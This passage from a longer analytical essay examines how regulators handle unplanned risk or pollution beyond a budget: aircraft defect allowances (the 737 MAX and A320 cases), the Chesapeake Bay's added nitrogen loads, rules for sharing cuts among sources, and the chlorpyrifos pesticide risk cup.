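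The one exception is when engineers know that the 50 bad parts exist but not which aircraft have them. They may then spread the risk over all 1,000. This fairly describes a passenger's risk, since any given aircraft has a 5% chance of carrying a bad part. But it also lets an operator with poor records keep flying when one with good records might have to ground some aircraft. A regulator can reduce that advantage by requiring early inspections to find the parts.

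EASA has a similar scheme for hazardous failures, such as those that seriously injure a few passengers without destroying the aircraft. It limits each to 1 in 10 million per hour at certification and 2 in 10,000 during repairs, and allows the affected fleet an expected 0.5 such events.

### Is the quarter really withheld?

Certification divides the whole target among the hundred assumed failure conditions, which gives each a limit of one in a billion. If it held back a quarter of the target, each limit would be 0.75 in a billion. The two figures of one in 10 million also have different scopes. The certification target covers only an aircraft's systems, while the figure in the defect guidance covers all airworthiness causes, including structural failures, which have their own certification rules. If an aircraft's systems used up their full target, they would leave nothing in the guidance's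 figure for structural failures or unforeseen defects.

EASA's guidance says only that it would be "possible to regard" the lifetime risk as having two parts. If the basic design used the whole target, the allowance for defects would bring the average to 1.25 in 10 million, which would amount to raising the target by a quarter.

Most designs probably leave some room below the risk target. EASA says it is difficult, if not impossible, to meet the minimum requirements without exceeding them in many areas, and that aircraft don't always fly at the weights, speeds and temperatures that strain them most. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era figures because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. But a good record across many aircraft types doesn't show how much room a particular type has. EASA also lists reasons why a type may carry more risk than the target allows, including design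 deficiencies and combinations of failures that nobody foresaw, which the reserve is meant to cover.

EASA's procedure does not keep a running total of an aircraft's defects either. Its steps for handling a defect are to find ways of reducing the risk, identify the exposed aircraft, estimate the rate, and check the repair programme against the individual and fleet limits. The fifteenth defect therefore gets the same allowance of 1.5 in 10,000 as the first. If all fifteen used their full allowance, they would take up 37.5% of the lifetime target instead of 25%, and a basic design that used 75% would bring the total to 112.5%.

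In practice, then, the quarter is a limit on each defect, and nobody has checked that the original design left a quarter of the target free. The rule is useful even if it didn't, because it stops a manufacturer from taking two years over a repair that should take two months.

### The 737 MAX after its first crash

A limit on repair time is reliable only if the estimate of the risk is accurate. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor caused the aircraft's software to push its nose down repeatedly. The software, called MCAS, acted without a command from the pilots, and most 737 MAX pilots didn't know it existed. The FAA issued an emergency directive eight days later, reminding pilots how to respond when the stabiliser on the tail moves by itself.

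In December the FAA estimated the remaining risk using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), a method for forecasting accidents from a known problem. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, if Boeing never corrected MCAS, there could be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft, even with the directive in force. That is about one crash every two years. The FAA expected a correction by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing everyone on board.

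EASA's method would probably also have allowed the fleet to keep flying, despite the forecast of 15 crashes. As a rough conversion, 4,800 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 432 million hours, so 15 crashes is about 3.5 per 100 million hours. At that rate, the reaction formula would allow each aircraft to fly about 4,300 hours, or 17 months, before it had to be corrected, and Boeing's correction was due in about seven months. The 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would have had an expected 0.02 crashes over those seven months, below the fleet limit of 0.1.

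The weakness was in the estimate, which relied on the FAA's assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. If the true figure had been one in 10, the risk would have been ten times as high, and EASA's formula would have allowed only about 430 hours, or seven weeks. Counting from the FAA's analysis in early December, that time would have run out in January, before the second crash.

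FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the outcome "catastrophic". The committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

The first crash was also evidence. Boeing had delivered about 240 of the aircraft by then, 19 months after certification. Even if all 240 had flown 250 hours a month for the whole period, the fleet would have flown only about 1.1 million hours, so one crash suggests a rate of at least 9 per 10 million flight hours. That is about 25 times the rate implied by the FAA's forecast, and at that rate EASA's formula would allow an aircraft to fly for only about 170 hours, or three weeks. One crash is weak evidence for a rate, and the FAA had reason to hope that its directive would reduce the danger, but a difference this large should have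 made it doubt the assumption about pilots. At the forecast rate, the chance of a second crash within five months of the first was only about 1%.

FAA administrator Steve Dickson told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the first accident at the time. In later written answers, he acknowledged that the FAA had already decided, when it issued the directive, that MCAS needed a design change. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to wait, arguing that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. If pilots are slower to recognise a runaway stabiliser than assumed, they may also be slower with other failures, and every risk estimate that counts on a quick response could be too low.

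The repair date was another uncertain input. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the correction would take perhaps six weeks, but in an analysis a few weeks later the FAA assumed a repair date of July 2019. A defect keeps using the allowance while its repair is delayed, so a regulator should recalculate how much it will use whenever the schedule changes.

Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, all with uncorrected software. Each delivery used up more of the fleet's allowance, and holding new aircraft at the factory, unlike grounding those already in service, would not have disrupted existing flights.

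### The A320 in November 2025

EASA allowed no repair time for a defect in the Airbus A320 family. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark went into an uncommanded descent for several seconds before the autopilot corrected it (Scramble, *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, 2025). Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. It asked for immediate changes to about 6,000 aircraft (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025).

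EASA issued an emergency directive on 28 November. It took effect at 23:59 UTC the next day, according to the Czech CAA's *Vydání Emergency EASA AD 2025-0268-E na letadla A319, A320 a 321* (2025). The FAA also issued a matching directive on 28 November, as it later recorded in the Federal Register (FAA, 2026). Airlines had to replace or modify one type of flight-control computer before an affected aircraft's next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

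EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, keeps these terms in force. It describes the worst case as an elevator movement that could overload the aircraft's structure. Based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus, it calls the computer only a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue incident. EASA therefore acted with less certainty about the cause than the FAA had about MCAS, and after an incident in which the rest of the flight was uneventful.

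The directive doesn't estimate the risk per hour, so the reaction table can't show whether the decision was stricter than necessary. With a fleet this large, the time allowed would have been short in any case. If the defect had added a risk of 2 in 10 million per hour to each of 6,000 aircraft, the fleet limit would have allowed an average of 83 hours per aircraft, or about ten days' flying. At the ceiling of 2 in a million per hour, it would have allowed 8 hours, or about a day's flying.

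The repair was also easy for most of the aircraft. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) described it as essentially reversing a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, although older aircraft needed new hardware. Under EASA's guidance, a quick and cheap repair should be done soon even if the table allows more time. Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS to revert to in this way, so the alternative to waiting was to ground the fleet for months.

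EASA's order followed the rule against averaging, because it restricted only the aircraft with the affected computer. The rest of the A320 family kept flying, including aircraft that had already been repaired. The directive also prohibited airlines from converting more aircraft to the affected configuration, so the number at risk could only fall.

Even so, the A320s had flown with the defect for four weeks after the JetBlue incident, and for some time before it. If all 6,000 had the faulty computer throughout those four weeks and flew at the usual rate, they flew about 1.4 million hours. At an assumed catastrophe risk of 2 in 10 million per hour, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.29, nearly three times the fleet limit. EASA doesn't charge these hours to the reserve, because its calculation adds up risk only during the period of corrective action. This makes sense for setting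 a deadline, since nobody can shorten a period that is already over. But it leaves out the risk before discovery, which for a well-hidden defect may be most of the total.

### Why the repair still has to happen

Neither European nor British rules let a defect remain charged to the reserve. EASA directives are meant to restore an acceptable level of safety. The UK Civil Aviation Authority accepts that experience may prove some certification assumptions wrong, and its *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition* calls for corrective action that restores safety to a level consistent with the certification requirements. After the repair, any remaining chance of a catastrophic failure must be within the ordinary limit of one in a billion per hour.

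This use of a reserve is stricter than in the 100-unit example, where an 8-unit hazard can occupy part of the reserve for as long as the hazard exists. An aircraft uses up its allowance hour by hour, and repairing the defect stops the loss but does not restore what has already been used.

The allowance is also too small to cover a serious defect for long. A defect that added a risk of 2.5 in 100 million per hour throughout an aircraft's 60,000-hour life would use up the entire quarter, leaving nothing for the other nine defects. To stay within a single defect's allowance over that life, it could add no more than 2.5 in a billion per hour, which is close to the limit for an ordinary failure condition.

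## What did regulators do when the Chesapeake Bay received more pollution than they had counted?

After setting the Chesapeake Bay's pollution budget in 2010, regulators identified extra pollution because a reservoir had filled with silt, the climate was changing, and the computer model that estimates what farms and towns release had been updated. The budget had no reserve, so somebody would have to offset the extra pollution by making further cuts and keeping them up every year. Regulators moved the reservoir's load into a separate shared plan, lowered existing targets to offset climate change, and temporarily raised the targets to make room for the loads that appeared in the updated model.

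The bay is a large estuary on the east coast of the United States, and its rivers drain parts of six states and Washington, D.C. Too much nitrogen and phosphorus feeds algal blooms, which can create "dead zones" with too little oxygen for fish and shellfish. The EPA's TMDL for the bay, completed in December 2010, limits nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment. The six states and Washington each have targets and a watershed implementation plan (WIP) for reaching them, originally by 2025. They work with the EPA in a partnership called the Chesapeake Bay Program, where senior officials on the Principals' Staff Committee agree on changes to the targets. The original nitrogen targets added up to about 200 million pounds a year. The figures below are for nitrogen unless stated otherwise.

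### A reserve with nothing in it

The EPA announced a "temporary reserve" of 5% in July 2010, when its regional administrator, Shawn Garvin, sent the jurisdictions their nutrient allocations. The EPA planned to update its pollution model twice in 2011, and the new results might require lower allocations. Capacasa (2010), in *Clarification on Watershed Implementation Plans and 2-Year Milestones*, explained that each jurisdiction had to describe extra measures it could take if it needed to cut nutrients by another 5%. It didn't have to include those measures in the data that the EPA used to test the jurisdiction's plan. The EPA would not lower the final allocations by 5% or impose its own limits to obtain the extra cut.

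The EPA therefore withheld nothing. On a total of 200 million pounds, a true 5% reserve would have left the jurisdictions 190 million. Under the temporary reserve, they received all 200 million but had to explain how they might get down to 190 million.

Such an explanation is still useful, because a state that has already planned its next cuts can make them sooner. But the EPA wanted the same contingency measures to be available if a state's main strategy cut pollution less than predicted, so a state whose strategy was failing could use them up before any new load appeared.

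Even a true 5% reserve would have covered less than half of the later additions, which came to about 21 million pounds a year. The reserve would also have been available only if the jurisdictions had kept to their lower allocations. *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals* (Russell, 2026) reports that the bay received an estimated 252.7 million pounds of nitrogen in 2025 against a target of 219.5 million, a figure that includes nitrogen falling from the air onto the water. That excess, from known sources, was more than three times the size of a 10-million-pound reserve.

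### The reservoir that filled up

The Susquehanna River carries about 41% of the nitrogen that reaches the bay. After its completion in 1928, the Conowingo Dam on the lower Susquehanna trapped some of this pollution, because sediment settled in its reservoir and took nutrients with it. Once a reservoir is full, it reaches dynamic equilibrium, in which storms scour out old sediment, new sediment replaces it, and over time as much leaves as arrives.

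Planners knew in 2010 that this would happen. Two reservoirs just upstream had filled decades earlier, one within about 10 years of the dam's construction and the other within about 20. The EPA's *Sediments behind the Susquehanna Dams Technical Documentation*, an appendix to the TMDL, estimated that Conowingo's reservoir had room for another 30 million tons of sediment and was gaining 2 million tons a year. At that rate it would fill in 15 to 20 years. If less sediment arrived and storms washed some out, it might take 25 to 30. The EPA assumed that the reservoir would keep trapping pollution at the current rate through 2025, the earliest date in its range of estimates.

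The reservoir filled sooner. By 2012 researchers were reporting that it was at or near equilibrium. According to the Chesapeake Bay Program's 2016 options paper, *Understanding the Effect of the Conowingo Dam and Reservoir*, the allocations were also out of date from the beginning, because the model behind them represented the reservoir as it had been in the mid-1990s, when it had more room than in 2010.

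The dam was a lost safeguard. A Pennsylvania farmer could spread exactly as much manure as before, and more of it would reach the bay. In 2010 the EPA had written that if trapping declined, it "would consider adjusting" the interim loads of Pennsylvania, Maryland and New York, the three states with land in the Susquehanna's watershed. This did not commit anyone to anything, so in 2016 the partners had to work out who should make the extra cuts. The options paper offered these choices:

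- All seven jurisdictions could share the cuts. All of them had benefited from the dam since 1928, either directly from cleaner water or indirectly from larger allocations. But some would have to do more work although none of their pollution passes through the reservoir.
- The Susquehanna watershed alone could make the cuts, meaning parts of Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland. This followed the principle of upstream responsibility that the EPA had proposed in 2010. It would also treat those states as responsible for filling the reservoir while ignoring what the others had gained from it, and might cost their cooperation.
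- The Susquehanna watershed could share the cuts with the whole of Maryland and Virginia, which had benefited from the dam. Virginia might consider this unfair too.

The most direct argument for including everyone comes from how the budget was built. While the reservoir was holding back nitrogen, every other river had more room under the limit, so the EPA could give larger allocations to places the Susquehanna never touches. If the upstream states absorb the whole loss, the others keep an advantage that depended on the dam. But the nutrients come from upstream, and the upstream states can do the most to stop them.

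The options paper also considered ignoring state borders, making the cuts wherever they were cheapest, and sending money to the places with the most left to cut, but the partners did not yet have software that could calculate this. They could require the cuts by 2025 or defer them. The paper warned that with a deferral, the bay would not meet its water quality standards in 2025 even if every jurisdiction reached its target.

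In December 2017 the committee decided to create a separate plan for the Conowingo load, with its own milestones. Pennsylvania, Maryland and New York completed the plan in 2021 and carry it out together through a steering committee. In July 2022 the Principals' Staff Committee agreed that the work could continue past 2025. This arrangement resembles the upstream option with a deferred deadline, although the states can pay for pollution cuts in one another's territory.

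The plan is supposed to remove about 6.7 million pounds of nitrogen a year. McDonnell (2024), in *Interim Targets Overview*, lists 6.41 million of this for Pennsylvania, 0.18 million for Maryland and 0.08 million for New York. Calling the plan "shared" hides that Pennsylvania accounts for 96% of the total.

### What the shared plan has achieved

The three states promised to put measures in place by 2025 that would achieve a quarter of the reduction, or 1.675 million pounds a year. In July 2025, *2024 Progress Overview* (Smith, 2025) put their progress at 0%. The states' own progress report of February 2026, *Conowingo WIP Programmatic and Numeric Two-Year Milestones* (Chesapeake Bay Program, 2026), referred readers to new 2026 and 2027 milestones for the revised goals.

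The EPA's *Evaluation of the Conowingo WIP Steering Committee's 2026-2027 Milestone Commitments* (April 2026) found that the actions planned for those two years would remove 245,300 pounds of nitrogen a year. This is less than 4% of the full 6.7 million pounds and 14.6% of the short-term goal, which was to reach 25% of the full amount by 2025. If every two-year plan added the same amount, the states would need about 55 years to finish. For phosphorus, the planned actions would meet 19.6% of the short-term goal. The EPA wrote that the planned activities "do not provide confidence" that the states would reach the 25% goals soon, and recommended further measures and dedicated funding.

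Most of the planned nitrogen cuts would come from Maryland, although its share of the load is small. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *Conowingo WIP* commitments for 2026 and 2027 include cuts of 164,550 pounds from Maryland, 77,200 from Pennsylvania and 2,500 from New York. These would cover about 91% of Maryland's share, 1% of Pennsylvania's and 3% of New York's.

The plan never had a secure source of money. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *Draft Actions/Decisions* (2020) records its finance team's assumption that the partners would ultimately have to fund the plan and that public money alone would not be enough. In January 2022, EPA said the shared plan might be competing for money and staff with the states' own cleanup plans. It suggested adding the Conowingo load to those plans instead, as the partners had done with the load from climate change (EPA, 2022).

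Most of the limited money goes to contracts that pay for results. Pennsylvania has signed ten, worth almost $28 million in total, according to Rowe, Whitcomb and colleagues' *Conowingo Watershed Implementation Plan Update*. Maryland awarded about $11.3 million in its first round, and one completed project removed 140,000 pounds of nitrogen in its first year. In October 2026 Maryland announced a second round of more than $12 million for five projects, including stream restoration, better manure storage and trees along riverbanks. These projects should remove more than 200,000 pounds a year and about a million pounds over their lifetimes. If they add to the earlier contracts instead of replacing ones that expire, the three states' planned cuts would rise to about 27% of the 2025 goal.

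Maryland pays only for pollution cuts that inspectors verify. It can buy them in Pennsylvania or New York and count them toward its own Conowingo obligations, according to PA Environment Digest's *Susquehanna River Basin Commission, MD Dept. Of Environment Award $12 Million+* (2026). This lets one state pay for cuts in another, but only to the extent that somebody is willing to buy them. The second round works out to about $12 per pound over the life of the projects. At that price, offsetting the whole Conowingo load would cost about $80 million a year.

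### The dam owner's contribution

The dam's owner is a possible source of money. In October 2025 Maryland reached a $340 million settlement with Constellation Energy as part of the process of renewing the dam's licence. The money is to be spread over the 50 years of the licence. Inside Climate News' *Maryland's Conowingo Dam Settlement Reasserts State's Clean Water Act Authority* lists its main uses:

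| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pollution reduction and resilience, including shorelines and underwater grasses | $87.6 million |
| Removing trash and debris | $77.8 million |
| Fish and eel passage | $28 million |
| A freshwater mussel hatchery | $23.3 million |
| Dredging studies and related work | $18.7 million |

The rest goes to other work, such as controlling invasive species. Only the first item is mainly for improving water quality, though mussels also filter the water. If Maryland spent all $87.6 million on pollution cuts at $12 a pound, spread evenly over 50 years, it would remove about 146,000 pounds a year, or 2% of the Conowingo load. The state hasn't yet decided to do so, and has given itself until December 2027 to evaluate possible uses for the settlement's water quality fund.

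Arguably, a dam owner should not have to pay for nitrogen that came from other people's farms and towns. Donald Boesch, an estuarine scientist, told Inside Climate News that the Susquehanna needed a further cut of 34 million pounds to meet the bay's goals, compared with about 6 million added by the full reservoir. The settlement places no binding duties on the upstream states where most of the river's nutrients originate. Boesch wanted the $88 million to help offset the reservoir's load.

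Dredging would restore the lost safeguard. The 2010 appendix estimated that removing sediment as fast as it arrived would cost about $48 million a year in 2009 prices. If nitrogen were the only reason to dredge, that would be about $16 a pound, compared with roughly $3 for planting cover crops and $9 for upgrading sewage plants. For phosphorus, dredging was cheaper than upgrading sewage plants, at about $14 a pound compared with $74. The same dredging removes both nutrients, so these figures overstate its cost when both count. Later studies by the Army Corps of Engineers and Maryland still put the cost at billions of dollars over several decades. The Corps is modeling different dredging options and expects to finish the model in 2027.

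### Charging climate change to each jurisdiction

More rain and heavier storms wash more nutrients off the land. At the end of 2017 the partners estimated that climate change would require extra cuts of 9.09 million pounds of nitrogen a year by 2025. They divided these cuts among the jurisdictions by the same method as the other targets. But in March 2018 the committee decided to improve the modelling before finalizing the figures, and asked the jurisdictions to describe their plans for climate change in the meantime.

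The 2020 estimate for nitrogen was 4.91 million pounds, 46% lower than the first estimate, but the estimate for phosphorus rose by 24%. If the committee had adopted the first estimate instead of waiting, Delaware would have had to cut ten times as much nitrogen as it eventually did. A regulator who defers a decision should expect some early estimates to be too high and others too low, as they were here, and should set a date to review them, as the committee did when it promised revised figures by 2021.

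The new modelling also suggested that if each jurisdiction offset the increase from its own area, the bay's deeper waters would meet their oxygen standards as well as they would have under the existing targets. Dividing the load this way left no remainder to negotiate over. Although the jurisdictions had not caused the rainfall, they could influence how much fertiliser and manure it washed away.

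The partners departed from this rule once, for New York. Its load was due to rise by 0.7 million pounds, or about 6% of its target, while no other jurisdiction faced an increase of more than 3%. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *WQGIT Decision on Climate Allocations*, named for the program's water quality team, records the result in millions of pounds a year:

| Jurisdiction | First estimate | Increase in its own load | Assigned cut |
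|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 4.135 | 1.683 | 1.811 |
| Virginia | 1.722 | 1.476 | 1.589 |
| Maryland | 2.194 | 1.061 | 1.142 |
| New York | 0.400 | 0.699 | 0.399 |
| Delaware | 0.397 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Washington, D.C. | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| West Virginia | 0.236 | −0.054 | 0 |
| Total | 9.089 | 4.908 | 4.986 |

New York received relief of 0.3 million pounds, which brought it back to its first estimate. West Virginia, where the model predicted a small fall in nitrogen, gave up the credit for it. The other five accepted cuts equal to about 108% of their own increases. The committee approved the figures in December 2020, and the jurisdictions were to account for them starting in 2022. Because the existing targets were based on the climate of the 1990s, the partners subtracted the extra load from them, lowering the total from 199.28 to 194.29 million pounds.

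The partners reopened the existing allocations with little conflict, partly because the estimate had halved by the time they had to agree and it was clear who was responsible for most of the load. Planning for the years after 2025 was harder. The estimate for 2035 was about 10.2 million pounds, roughly double the 2025 figure. At that level, some of the load would remain even after each jurisdiction offset its own increase, and someone would have to take it on. The water quality team split evenly over whether the extra reductions should come only from diffuse sources such as farms or from sewage plants as well. It eventually agreed only to state that the load would double and was "an ongoing concern". New York asked the committee to record that future shares should take fairness into account.

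### Raising the target for model updates

The partners can't measure pollution from every field, so they estimate most of it with a model, the Chesapeake Assessment Scenario Tool (CAST). The jurisdictions' current plans, and the targets set for them in July 2018, used the 2017 version. When analysts put the same plans into the 2019 version, the predicted load was 2.76 million pounds higher. The 2021 version added another 5.81 million pounds. The jurisdictions could do everything they had promised and still miss their targets by more than before, because the estimate had changed.

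A set of slides from December 2022, *Dealing with unaccounted loads*, proposed postponing these loads until after 2025 and raising the interim target from 199.3 to 207.9 million pounds. The jurisdictions would then have to make the same effort as in their original plans. According to one slide, they could "claim some success in 2025" for carrying out those plans. The proposal would also have postponed the 4.99 million pounds for climate change, which the committee had already agreed to count.

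The partners adopted a different version in 2023. They kept the climate cut and calculated the rest with a newer version of the model, which made the additional load larger. The adopted total follows from these steps:

- The original targets came to 199.28 million pounds.
- Subtracting 4.99 million for climate change gave 194.29 million, the climate-adjusted planning target.
- Adding 9.66 million for model updates gave 203.95 million, the interim target.

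The adopted interim target of 203.95 million pounds allows about a million pounds more than the proposal, to account for model updates. The proposed target was 207.9 million pounds before subtracting the climate load, which would have lowered it to 202.9 million.

This is a real example of raising the target, although the increase is supposed to be temporary. The partners call the 9.66 million pounds "unaccounted additional loads", which McDonnell defines as the extra effort that model updates show is needed to meet water quality standards. Even if every jurisdiction reached its interim target, the bay would still receive 9.66 million pounds too much, plus the Conowingo load, which the interim targets leave out.

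The best reason for raising the target was that everyone could accept updates to the model more easily if they required no extra work before 2025. If a more accurate version requires a state to cut more pollution, the state has a motive to dispute the data and keep the old version in use. According to the slides, using the 2019 version, which had a known error, was "not defensible", and the proposal could simplify an argument about fertiliser data. States had also designed their programmes and budgets around the 2018 targets, and frequent changes would make long projects harder to plan.

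However, under the definition the committee discussed in September 2023, only a "positive difference" between the new and old estimates counts. An update that raises a jurisdiction's predicted load also raises its target, making it easier to meet, but an update that lowers the predicted load doesn't lower the target. The 2021 version of the model had reduced predicted phosphorus by 0.32 million pounds in Maryland and 0.21 million in Virginia. The December 2022 proposal would have lowered the two states' phosphorus targets by those amounts, but the adopted targets didn't include the reductions. Over many updates, the targets would rise even if the model's errors cancelled out.

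The cause of the higher estimates also matters. Smith attributes the additional loads to "facts on the ground changing" since the partners made their commitments, while McDonnell attributes them to updated model inputs. These could be the same thing if the new inputs include more fertiliser or more buildings. But a correction to old data belongs in the margin of safety, which for the bay's nutrients is implicit, so there is no stated amount to draw on. If known sources are polluting more, adding the increase to the target lets them expand without offsetting it.

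Delaware shows why it matters to distinguish old errors from growth. Its nitrogen load rose from 6.61 million pounds in 2009 to 7.14 million in 2024, and its progress score was 0%. Smith attributes this to loads growing faster than cleanup work. Delaware also received the largest relative increase in its target, 1.1 million pounds or about 24%. Some of that increase may be a fair correction for old errors, but the adjustment doesn't separate errors from growth.

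The higher target also increases the reported progress. The reported figure for 2025 is 57% of the required nitrogen reduction since 2009. It would be 51% without the 9.66 million pounds for model updates, and 47% with the Conowingo load included.

### How the treatments compare

| Added load | Nitrogen, million pounds a year | Who has to cut | Deadline | Would full compliance offset it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
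| Full reservoir | 6.7 | Pennsylvania, Maryland and New York | A quarter by 2025; no final date | Only in part by 2025 |
| Climate change to 2025 | 5.0 | Every jurisdiction except West Virginia | 2025, later extended to 2030 | Yes |
| Model updates | 9.7 | Nobody yet | After 2030 | No |

Only the climate load, the smallest of the three, led to lower 2025 targets for individual jurisdictions. The partners left the other 16.3 million pounds, about three quarters of the total, out of the targets they use to judge each jurisdiction's main plan.

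How regulators accounted for the additional pollution affected the accounts more than the water, because the jurisdictions had not met their existing targets. In 2025 they were 33 million pounds short, which was more than all the later additions combined. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Decades Later, Big Gap Persists For Key Chesapeake Bay Pollution Goals* (2026), the cleanup has missed all three of its nutrient deadlines, most recently in 2025.

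In 2024 Pennsylvania released 104.5 million pounds against an interim target of 77.1 million, and had achieved 22% of its required reduction. Its plan was inadequate from the start, since under the 2017 model the state would have missed its original target by 8.6 million pounds even with every measure in place. Listing another 6.4 million pounds for Pennsylvania because of Conowingo balances the shared plan on paper, but most of that load is still reaching the bay.

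The bay has still improved. Nitrogen fell by 15% between 2009 and 2025, and sewage plants accounted for almost two thirds of the reduction. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *Chesapeake Bay Earns High Marks in Report, but Trouble Spots Persist* (2026) cites a University of Maryland assessment that found the bay's overall health at its highest point in decades. These gains are a reason not to treat a missed target as a failed cleanup. But the same assessment also found persistent trouble spots, so the gains don't show whether the partners can safely leave the extra loads uncounted.

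The partners will have to revisit all these loads when they replace the present targets. Under an agreement they revised in 2025, the jurisdictions will work toward the existing targets until 2030. By the end of 2030 they are to update the models, adopt new targets and write plans for meeting them by 2040. Federal support for this schedule has been in some doubt since the Trump administration repealed an executive order coordinating the cleanup (CBS News, *Trump administration repeals order coordinating Chesapeake Bay cleanup and restoration*). In November 2026, though, *After Trump order targeted Chesapeake Bay cleanup, feds say they remain committed* (Willis, 2026) reported that federal regulators were not backing out. Even if the partners keep to the schedule, the jurisdictions could have until 2040 to offset a load that first appeared in the 2019 model.

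## When existing allocations are cut, who gives up room?

A regulator could make room for an 8-unit hazard by cutting every source's allocation by 10% or one source's by more than half, and the total risk would be the same. The size of the hazard therefore doesn't determine whose allocation to cut. The regulator needs another rule, and different rules depend on different facts about causes, costs and benefits. American pesticide regulators faced this choice over the insecticide chlorpyrifos and avoided it by banning every food use at once, but a court overturned the ban.

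### Five rules for sharing a cut

Suppose the three sources in the 100-unit example are chemical plants called A, B and C, with allocations of 40, 25 and 15. The regulator keeps the reserve at 20, so the plants must give up 8 units between them. All but the first of these rules need an added assumption:

- Equal percentages: every plant loses 10%, whatever the facts.
- Whoever causes the hazard: the 8 units come from a storage tank at C. C must cut its other risks by 8, so that its total including the tank stays at 15.
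- Whoever benefited from its being overlooked: the regulator once let B expand from 17 units to 25, because the accounts showed room that the hidden hazard was already using. B gives the 8 units back.
- Wherever reduction is cheapest: B can remove its first 5 units for $1 million each and any more for $5 million each. A can remove units for $3 million each and C for $6 million each. B removes 5 and A removes 3.
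- Wherever the lost benefit is smallest: the plants have no safety equipment left to add and can only produce less. A makes a paint solvent that customers can easily replace, B makes fertiliser, and C is the only supplier of a medicine. A gives up all 8.

| Rule | A (had 40) | B (had 25) | C (had 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Whoever causes the hazard | 40 | 25 | 7 |
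| Whoever benefited | 40 | 17 | 15 |
| Cheapest reduction | 37 | 20 | 15 |
| Smallest lost benefit | 32 | 25 | 15 |

An equal percentage cut is quick, because the regulator needs no evidence about causes or costs. But if C caused the hazard, it would lose only 1.5 of the 8 units, so it would have little reason to prevent the next one. Charging C for all 8 corrects this, but also gives C a reason not to report hazards it finds. Sometimes the regulator has nobody to charge, as when the owner of a leaking mine went out of business decades ago.

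The third rule requires the regulator to work out what it would have done with better information. That is easy if one plant expanded into room that didn't exist. If the regulator was instead slightly too generous to every plant, they all benefited, and the rule would again produce equal percentage cuts. The argument for making every Chesapeake state share the Conowingo cuts relied on this kind of shared benefit.

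With the assumed costs, the cheapest set of cuts comes to $14 million. Cutting every allocation by the same percentage would cost $23.5 million, and making C remove all 8 units would cost $48 million. But the plants that make the cuts don't have to be the ones that pay for them. The regulator could cut every allocation by 10% and let the plants trade, which would keep the total at $14 million. B would then remove 5 units instead of the required 2.5 and sell the difference, 1 unit to A and 1.5 to C. At $3 million a unit, C would pay $4.5 million instead of the $9 million its own cut would cost, and B would make a profit.

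Counting lost benefits takes into account people outside the plants, such as patients who need C's medicine. It also requires the regulator to compare a medicine with a solvent, and every plant's owner will say its product is essential. This rule can give the opposite result from charging whoever causes the hazard. If the leaking tank belongs to the only maker of a medicine, charging the cause takes more than half of that maker's allocation, while counting lost benefits takes nothing.

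In practice, regulators may cut the sources they know most about and can most easily control. In *How "Total" Are "Total Maximum Daily Loads"?* (1998), Wenig found that the Clean Water Act gives states wide discretion over which polluters must cut. The EPA's dioxin budget for the Columbia River basin required reductions only from pulp mills, although there were other sources. The mills sued. A district court found the EPA's approach reasonable because the mills were the main source and the agency lacked the data to set limits for other factories and sewage plants. An appeals court upheld the decision without discussing this point.

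Wenig found the EPA's reasoning somewhat appealing but superficial, because a fair and efficient division would also consider what each source would have to spend relative to its pollution and profits, and what it contributes to the local economy. Wenig also pointed out that a pollution budget can overlook some of the people who cause a shortage of room. People who draw water from a river leave less to dilute pollution, but a budget that covers only pollutants puts the whole cut on polluters.

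### The pesticide risk cup

US law limits how much of a pesticide may remain on food. EPA must set a separate limit, called a tolerance, for every combination of pesticide and food. For example, turnip roots could carry 1 part per million of chlorpyrifos and turnip tops 0.3, according to Judge Stras in *Red River Valley Sugarbeet Growers Association v. Regan* (2023).

Since 1996 EPA has had to judge each tolerance by a person's total exposure to the pesticide. EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocation* (2024) explains that a tolerance is safe only if there is a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure". The total includes residues in food and drinking water and exposure at home, but not exposure at work. Regulators call the limit on this total the risk cup, and each use of the pesticide fills part of it. The law also presumes an extra tenfold safety factor for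 infants and children, which makes the cup a tenth of the size it would otherwise be, but the test does not set aside a reserve.

The insecticide chlorpyrifos had been on the market since 1965 when EPA first applied the stricter 1996 standard to it. EPA's *Chlorpyrifos*, a history of the agency's decisions, records that in 2000 the manufacturers agreed to end most household uses, phase out termite treatments and stop all use on tomatoes. Most farm uses survived, and by 2017 chlorpyrifos was the most widely used conventional insecticide in the country. Companies that sold it for both homes and farms could choose which sales to give up, a choice that is much harder when the uses belong to competitors.

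In 2002 EPA concluded that exposure from food and drinking water was not a concern. In 2007 two environmental groups petitioned the agency to revoke every tolerance, citing new studies of harm from exposure early in life. In 2015 EPA proposed to do so because it now estimated that total exposure, driven by drinking water, exceeded the safe level. In 2017 it denied the petition instead, saying the science about children's brain development was unresolved.

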